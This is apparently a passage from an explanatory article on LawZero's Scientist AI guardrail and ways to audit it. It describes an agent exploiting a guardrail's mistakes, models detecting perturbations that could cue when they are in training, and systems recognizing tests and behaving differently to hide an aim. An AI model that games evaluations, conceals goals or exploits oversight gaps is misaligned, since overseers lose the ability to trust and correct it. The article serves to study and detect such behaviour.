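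An agent working under the guardrail could also search for the guardrail's innocent mistakes and exploit them for its own purposes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed that the system reject questions when it rates its answers as unreliable, but a system that has missed a theory altogether may not detect that its answers are unreliable.

### What LawZero has measured

Neither factor in the theorem has a published value. LawZero describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). According to the paper, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Estimating R_shell by sampling would also be impractical, because it includes bands of very accurate networks, which random weights almost never produce.

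LawZero doesn't appear to have reported a trained Scientist AI by early December 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

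In the experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers masked some of an existing language model's internal activations during one sentence, or added random noise to them, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often answer perfectly. Engineers use this kind of masking, called dropout, during training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training. If so, a hidden optimizer would have a cue for when to behave well.

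### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test of disinterest is to ask the network the same question with different stakes. An auditor gives it the same rat trial twice and asks how likely the additive is to build up in the liver, saying once that the company will sell the additive if the answer is low and once that nobody will act on the answer. The plan to sell is no evidence about the chemistry, so the exact posterior is the same both times, and any consistent difference is an error that depends on the stakes. The auditor shouldn't ask whether buyers will fall ill, because the correct answer to that does depend on the sale.

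The auditor doesn't need to know the exact posterior for this test, because it cancels out of the comparison. If each report has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 100 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.02. In half the pairs, the auditor should reverse the stakes so that a low answer stops the sale. A network biased toward the sale would shift its answers in opposite directions in the two halves, while one that only reacts to the mention of a sale would shift them in the same direction in both.

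*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* fitted the hidden belief on two ways of framing a problem and tested it on a third. An auditor could adapt this method into a more general test by fitting the belief on questions with nothing at stake, then checking whether answers to high-stakes questions deviate from it in a particular direction.

Matched questions work less well if the network recognizes them as a test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced current systems already recognize tests and behave differently as a result.

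Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test the theorem's premises. Researchers could train many networks independently, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare. A search that found none would prove little, because even with 300 networks the true fraction could still be as high as 1%. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other quantities available to the training process predict which networks in a group are dangerous. If they do, C_bad could be large.

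Several causes can produce nearly the same low report about the additive, and no one test identifies them all.

| Cause | Report | Effect of more training | Changes with the stakes? | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | 0.171 | Moves toward 0.285 | No | Further training |
| Theory 3 never found | 0.131 | May stay at 0.131 | No | Scoring theories that outsiders suggest |
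| Altered rewards | 0.129 | Stays at 0.129 | No | Audit of the rewards |
| Hidden aim | Any | Depends on the aim | Often | Matched questions |

The sampler trained on altered rewards would pass the matched-question test, because it reports 0.129 regardless of who asks or what they plan to do. The engineers altered the rewards for a purpose, and the network reproduces the resulting error without responding to any consequence. An auditor could find the alteration by comparing theory 3's reward of 0.006 with its prior times likelihood of 0.06.
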